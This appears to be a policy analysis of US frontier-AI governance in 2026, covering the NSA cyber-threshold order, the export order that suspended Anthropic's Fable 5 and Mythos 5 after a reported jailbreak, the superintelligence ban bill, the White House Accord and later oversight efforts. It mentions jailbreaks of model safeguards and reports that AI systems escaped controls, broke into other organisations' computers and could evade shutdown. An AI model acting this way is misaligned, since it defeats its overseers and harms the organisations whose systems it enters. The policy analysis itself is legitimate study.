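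They first had to design classified tests of advanced cyber capabilities and set a threshold above which a model would count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials.

The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask the government whether a model still under development met the threshold. If it did, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and could choose those partners together with officials. In the same order, Trump wanted hospitals, banks and utilities to get access to such tools where appropriate. The aim was to give defenders a head start, so that a rural hospital, for example, could find and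 repair the flaws in its software before criminals had an equally capable model.

The order gave the NSA no power to keep a model off the market, even if the agency concluded that the model was too dangerous for anyone to have. Trump specified that nothing in section 3 authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. He was stricter with users than with developers, telling the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

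The threshold was still a change from earlier policy. Biden's order had used training compute to decide who must report, and the AI Action Plan had set no threshold. Trump's order classifies models by what they can do, but it covers only cyber capabilities, leaving out biological weapons and the ability to evade human control. It also puts the NSA in charge of measurement, while the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, is only consulted.

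Keeping the tests classified is partly justified, because a published test could show attackers which techniques work. But it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the threshold is sensible. The order allows agencies to share their assessments with developers, so a company may at least learn how its own model performed.

The order was voluntary for the leading AI companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all called it an important step, Fortune (2026) reported, and Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed it with some criticism.

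### Nineteen days without Fable 5

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that both models were now subject to export controls. The controls covered every location outside the United States and all foreign persons inside it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that they applied even to Anthropic employees who were not citizens. The export rule of January 2025 had exempted most such employees.

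Anthropic disabled both models for all customers that evening, although Lutnick had not forbidden Americans to use them. The company argued that the scope of the directive left it no choice. It said Fable 5 was deployed to "hundreds of millions of people", and it presumably had no quick way to check each user's nationality.

There is little public evidence about the danger, and most of it comes from Anthropic. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, the company wrote that the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way to get past the model's safeguards. As far as it could tell, the jailbreak consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic had watched a demonstration that found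 a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known. It added that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same.

RANE (2026), a risk intelligence firm, gave a more alarming account. The order reportedly came after Amazon gave the administration a report of a jailbreak that allowed access to Mythos 5 in a way that threatened national security. The White House then became concerned that China might gain access to the model.

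Both accounts include a jailbreak but differ on how serious it was and which model it exposed. Anthropic had an obvious commercial reason to call the finding minor. Amazon had invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, so it was less likely to be exaggerating to hurt a competitor. Without the report or the government's analysis, outsiders cannot tell which account is more accurate.

Anthropic also defended its safeguards more generally. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private groups had spent thousands of hours trying to break them, and nobody had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous cyber abilities. The company conceded that someone probably would eventually, because perfect resistance did not seem possible for any developer. It therefore aimed to ensure that jailbreaks were either narrow or required a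 lot of resources, and to catch attackers by monitoring use of the model. The company wrote that applying the government's standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

This is a serious problem for anyone designing a tripwire, because Karnofsky's scheme requires safeguards that reliably stop a determined user. If Anthropic is right about jailbreaks, no company can promise that for long, so a strict tripwire would keep every sufficiently dangerous model off the market until somebody solved the jailbreak problem. A looser rule could tolerate narrow jailbreaks, but then an official would have to decide which ones are narrow enough to allow.

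Anthropic's point about GPT-5.5 is good evidence that removing Fable 5 alone did little to protect anyone from that particular trick. But it does not show that the ability was harmless, because both models could be dangerous.

The Commerce Department partly eased the order on 26 June and lifted it on 30 June, after Anthropic made commitments to the government. Forlini (2026) reported that the government worked with the company to strengthen security before the models became available again. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reported that Anthropic restored customers' access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

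### How close June came to a tripwire halt

The five questions about binding halts give very different answers for the two measures of June 2026.

| Question | Executive Order 14409 | Export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Was there a trigger? | A threshold for cyber capabilities, kept secret | None published |
| Who measured it? | The NSA | Amazon, reportedly, supplied the first evidence; no government test is public |
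| Was anyone obliged to stop? | No | Yes, Anthropic had to stop giving foreign nationals access |
| Who could enforce that duty? | Nobody | The Commerce Department, under export law |
| Could it survive a change of president? | Only if the next president kept it | Only if the next administration kept it |

The order of 2 June gave the government a threshold and an expert agency to apply it, but no power to act on the result. The government gained that power with the order of 12 June, which had no published threshold. If it had combined the NSA's tests with Lutnick's letter, it would have had most of a system for halting deployment when a model crossed a threshold, at least for cyberattacks.

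The export order was binding and required only one letter from Lutnick. The models were unavailable within hours. Biden's reporting rules had included no comparable power.

However, he restricted only access to the models, not their training. Anthropic could have kept training Mythos 5 with its American staff, used it internally and built a larger successor. It could also have sold Fable 5 to any American whose citizenship it had checked, including one who wanted to attack a power station. American customers lost access only because of how Anthropic complied.

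The order's legal authority was also open to dispute. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known American use of export control authorities of this kind. The government's best argument is that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it control technology shared with foreigners inside the country as well as abroad, and that courts usually defer to officials on national security. The best counterargument is that Anthropic's customers never receive the model, because they only send it questions and get answers while the weights stay on the company's machines. Treating each answer as an export would stretch a law written for goods, software and technical information. Anthropic complied with the order, and the department lifted it after 18 days, which left little time for a court to decide.

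Officials might answer that speed matters more than procedure when millions of people are already using a model. That is a fair defence of the first few days, but a weaker one of having no published criteria at the end of the month, because other developers still could not tell what would lead to a similar letter.

Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. The Romney group's 2024 bill had proposed a roughly similar process, with written reasons and a right of appeal.

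The episode shows that the administration's general hostility to regulation did not reliably predict how it would act in a particular case. On 2 June Trump ruled out compulsory licensing under his own order, and ten days later his Commerce Secretary imposed a licensing requirement on two models. The two actions did not conflict legally, because Trump had limited only what section 3 of the order authorised, not the department's other powers. In practice, though, the administration now had both a policy against preclearance and a way to withdraw a model.

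The White House was reportedly worried about China, which fits what officials had been saying since 2025, when Vance promised in Paris to keep dangerous capabilities away from adversaries. The case is therefore strong evidence that the administration would stop a model to keep it from a rival, but weaker evidence of what it would do about an American terrorist or a model that nobody could control. It also complicates Vance's worry about pausing while China does not, because for nearly three weeks officials kept one of America's leading developers from selling its best models, and they seem to have believed that this would help against China.

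### Voluntary cooperation after Fable

According to Forlini, the government worked closely with OpenAI before the launch of GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google announced on 21 July that it had given officials early access to a cybersecurity model. Both companies were free to refuse, but they had just watched a competitor lose its newest products, which gave them a strong reason to volunteer. The voluntary framework may therefore have worked partly because companies feared similar losses, even though the framework itself did not threaten them.

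The 60 days for designing the framework ended on 1 August. Three days later, officials reviewed it at the White House with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies, but would not publish it. Forlini could not establish whether it was final. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller developers were unhappy about the secrecy. They had the most to lose from it because the large companies had seen the document. Vance had warned in Paris about safety rules that benefit incumbents, and an unpublished framework discussed with the biggest developers fits that warning better than Biden's published thresholds did.

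### A bill that joins a ban to a pause

During the summer, leading developers disclosed that their AI systems had escaped controls and broken into other organisations' computers, and calls for federal limits grew much stronger.

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, responded with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* dates the bill to 3 September, but the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) date it to 23 September. The sponsors also described the banned technology in two different ways, so they may have announced an early version and revised it.

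| Text | Level of ability | Range of tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Significantly outperforms all humans | Essentially all cognitive tasks |
| Sponsors' summary of the bill | Matches or exceeds human performance | A broad range of domains or tasks |
| Sponsors' press release | Exceeds human performance | Most domains |

Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives the first of the sponsors' definitions, and a press release reprinted by the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* gives the second. The summary's wording is much broader. A model that writes, translates, programs and answers medical questions about as well as a person arguably matches humans across a broad range of tasks, so the definition might cover products already on sale. It also covers a system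 that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The press release's wording would cover fewer of today's models, though a court would still have to decide how many domains count as "most".

Both texts add a second test, of danger instead of general ability. A system would also count as superintelligence if it could disempower humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government. A regulator would find this hard to measure, for the same reason that nobody can run Karnofsky's ideal experiment on pathogens.

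The ban would be permanent. Unlike the 2025 statement, the summary by Sanders and Casar lists no conditions for lifting it.

For other advanced AI, they proposed a pause until a new cabinet-level department was running and had established safety rules and a process for reviewing models. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, the Los Angeles Times reported. The department would monitor frontier models throughout their existence, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities such as evading a shutdown command, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence.

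The bill therefore combines a ban that applies from the start, a pause that requires no test result to begin, and later monitoring that resembles a tripwire, because officials who found a dangerous capability would make the developer remove it. As examples of other capabilities the bill would halt, Casar named developing biochemical weapons and building new AI in place of humans. Karnofsky's list of tripwires includes close equivalents of both.

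The pause would end when the government had finished its own preparations, whereas a tripwire halt ends when the developer's safeguards work. This is a weakness because a president could end the pause within months by appointing a friendly secretary and approving weak rules. A president could also prolong it by leaving the post empty, and even a company with excellent safeguards would have to wait.

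The penalties are the harshest in any federal proposal since 2023. People who violated or circumvented the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, twice the maximum in the Romney group's bill. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution and loss of their charters. Dissolution would deter a firm that expects to earn billions from a forbidden model, while a fine of $1 million a day might not.

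The bill would commit the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent anyone from building superintelligence anywhere. This only partly answers the usual objection about competition with China, because the domestic ban would not depend on those agreements. American companies would have to stop first, and diplomats would then have to persuade other countries to follow. Supporters can reply that the United States would be more credible in asking others for a ban if it had one itself, and that a company forbidden to build superintelligence cannot lose control of it, whatever China does.

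Some employees of the leading companies endorsed the bill. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, thought that current development would most likely end in an existential catastrophe. The Los Angeles Times nonetheless considered the bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, which had struggled to agree on much milder rules. The bill's two sponsors were both progressives, so it is weak evidence of what the rest of Congress would accept, but it matters because it turned the idea of an outright ban into legislative text.

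### The FRONTIER Act

Congress was also considering a more modest bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would set requirements for internal risk management, corporate governance and independent evaluation of frontier developers, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's analysis. Similar ideas appear in several state laws. The bill has support from both parties, which gives it a better chance of passing than the ban.

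Those requirements would work well alongside a tripwire but are not one, because an evaluation alone does not require anyone to withdraw a model. A law of this kind would add an outside party with a legal role in the measurement.

### The White House Accord

Trump resisted the pressure for limits. He does not share the fear that people could lose control of AI, and he maintains that its development cannot be held back, according to *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, a Czech news report from iDNES.cz. The Los Angeles Times noted that his resistance to oversight put him at odds with Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk. In 2023 the White House had talked about future regulation while negotiating with the companies, but by 2026 some of the companies' leaders wanted more restraint than the president did.

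On 29 September Trump invited technology executives to the White House and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six of them: Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft and Amazon had both joined the voluntary commitments of 2023.

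The name is misleading, because the Accord covers frontier models in general. On the same day, Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" wherever the law allowed (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). He also wanted a proposed federal definition within 60 days. CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. If Congress wrote the new usage into law, a bill to prohibit "super intelligence" would read as a ban on all AI, and supporters of a narrower ban would need another term.

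Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* reproduces much of the one-page text, in which each company promises four layers of control. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that officials met the signatories on 3 December and agreed on dates.

| Layer | What each company promised | Date agreed in December |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
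| Internal team | Check that the controls work, and fix problems | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Oversee the teams and auditors, and make sure that problems are fixed | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The Accord improves on the 2023 commitments by applying during training and requiring an outside assessment. It also names the danger of a model entering other computer systems on its own. This is an early form of loss of control, which Lutnick had left off CAISI's list of dangers in 2025. The administration had evidently accepted that a model could do this, although one of its senior officials had dismissed "so-called existential risk" a year before.

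But the companies promise to fix problems without promising to stop in the meantime. If an auditor found that a model could guide a novice through making a nerve agent, the company could keep selling the model while engineers worked on a fix and still comply with the Accord. The Accord is weaker on this point than the Seoul commitments of 2024, which several of the same companies had made and which included a duty to stop.

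Each company also picks its own auditor. The Accord does not establish a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out, although the signatories are to meet regularly to set standards. The required independent board committee helps a little, because directors who have read a bad report would find it harder to claim later that they did not know.

No agency can enforce the Accord, which Trump called "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". The signatories wrote that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

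The voluntary approach also carries antitrust risk. Plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the developers' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development, and Crowell & Moring warned that regular meetings on standards might raise similar concerns. Competitors who agree to hold back a product can break antitrust law even if their reasons are good. A statute could require all the developers to stop, or exempt an agreement to stop from antitrust law, but the Accord can do neither. A company that wants to halt only if its rivals do too could therefore still face antitrust liability for making that agreement with them.

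### A dialogue with China

Trump had also met Xi Jinping that September. Reuters reported that on 25 September the United States announced a channel for dealing with AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the two governments, with the next exchange due by November. The Chinese statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two presidents had agreed that safeguards were necessary, according to an iDNES.cz headline.

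An incident channel would be useful even if neither country limits its developers. If an AI agent built in California broke into a Chinese bank during a test, Beijing might mistake the break-in for an American attack, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation. The channel would also give each government a reason to find out what its own companies' systems were doing.

The dialogue confirms that the administration's rejection of global AI governance left room for talks between two governments, as Kratsios's praise of statesmen and sovereign nations had suggested in 2025. Neither government announced a threshold, an inspection or a duty to stop, so the dialogue does not confirm that talks would lead to limits. Vance had objected to a pause because China might not join it. The dialogue gave the administration a chance to ask China to join one, but it is not known to have done so.

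### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its other leaders include Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission. Vance is a member, and David Sacks and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside government. The Force has 120 days, until February 2027, to write a report for Trump.

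The reported charter covers cybersecurity, biological threats, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from excessive regulation. It also covers whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around safeguards, according to the Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

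Clayton seemed to favour such a duty. In October he argued that Americans wanted the government to be the "cop on the beat", and said developers could not blame an autonomous system for what it did. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said in an interview that MeriTalk summarised in *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Force had also warned laboratories it would not tolerate a failure to take responsibility. Clayton added, however, that the government should not hold companies back from new developments.

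A duty to report incidents would restore part of what Trump ended on his first day in office, but incident reports come after something has gone wrong, while the reports Biden required could have revealed a danger before a model's release. Incident reports would help show whether existing safeguards work, and they could trigger a halt if Congress or the president named the incidents that require one. Clayton was talking about responsibility for harm and a faster response to it, which is closer to product liability than to a halt.

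Democratic Representative Lori Trahan complained that the Force had no durable strategy backed by Congress, and fellow Democrat Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce real protections or only good publicity. Trahan's criticism is stronger, because Trump created the Force himself and a successor could abolish it just as easily. Gottheimer's question will be easier to judge once the report is out.

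### A new Congress

Democrats won control of both the House and the Senate in the midterm elections of 3 November. Franzen's *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (2026) cites an Associated Press count of at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts that changed hands. Later that month, WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) put the House at 256 Democrats to 169 Republicans and the Senate at 55 to 44, with a few seats not included.

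Candidates from both parties had campaigned on AI, mostly on jobs, electricity bills and children's safety. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, doubted that AI had decided many votes but thought strong legislation was now much more likely. Revell (2026), in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, pointed out that Trump could still veto bills.

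The change is smaller than it looks because Democrats would still need Republican votes. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so 55 Democrats would need five Republicans. If Trump vetoed the bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone voted. On WilmerHale's count, the Democrats would be 12 senators and 34 representatives short.

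| Step | Votes needed | Democrats, on WilmerHale's count | Shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overcome a Senate filibuster | 60 | 55 | 5 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 55 | 12 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 256 | 34 |

These figures also depend on every Democrat agreeing, but the National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* found Democrats divided over licensing, liability and taxes. In its view, the filibuster favoured bipartisan bills such as the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. Supporters might also attach a measure to a bill that Trump could hardly refuse, such as the annual defence authorisation.

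The Democrats' leading proposals were closer to compulsory testing than to a ban. Maria Cantwell, who was in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wanted enforceable safety standards written by NIST, independent audits before a model's release and mandatory incident reports. If a model that failed its audit could not go on sale, the requirement would be a statutory tripwire halt on deployment. If the audit only produced a report, the requirement would do little more than give legal force to the third layer of the Accord. Trahan had drafted a bill to let people sue developers for harm their systems cause, which might make a company withdraw a dangerous model without a government order.

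From January 2027, the new Democratic majority can call executives to testify and demand documents without Trump's signature. It could also ask Lutnick what evidence he had when he stopped Fable 5, and what would make him do so again. House committee leaders had already asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them.
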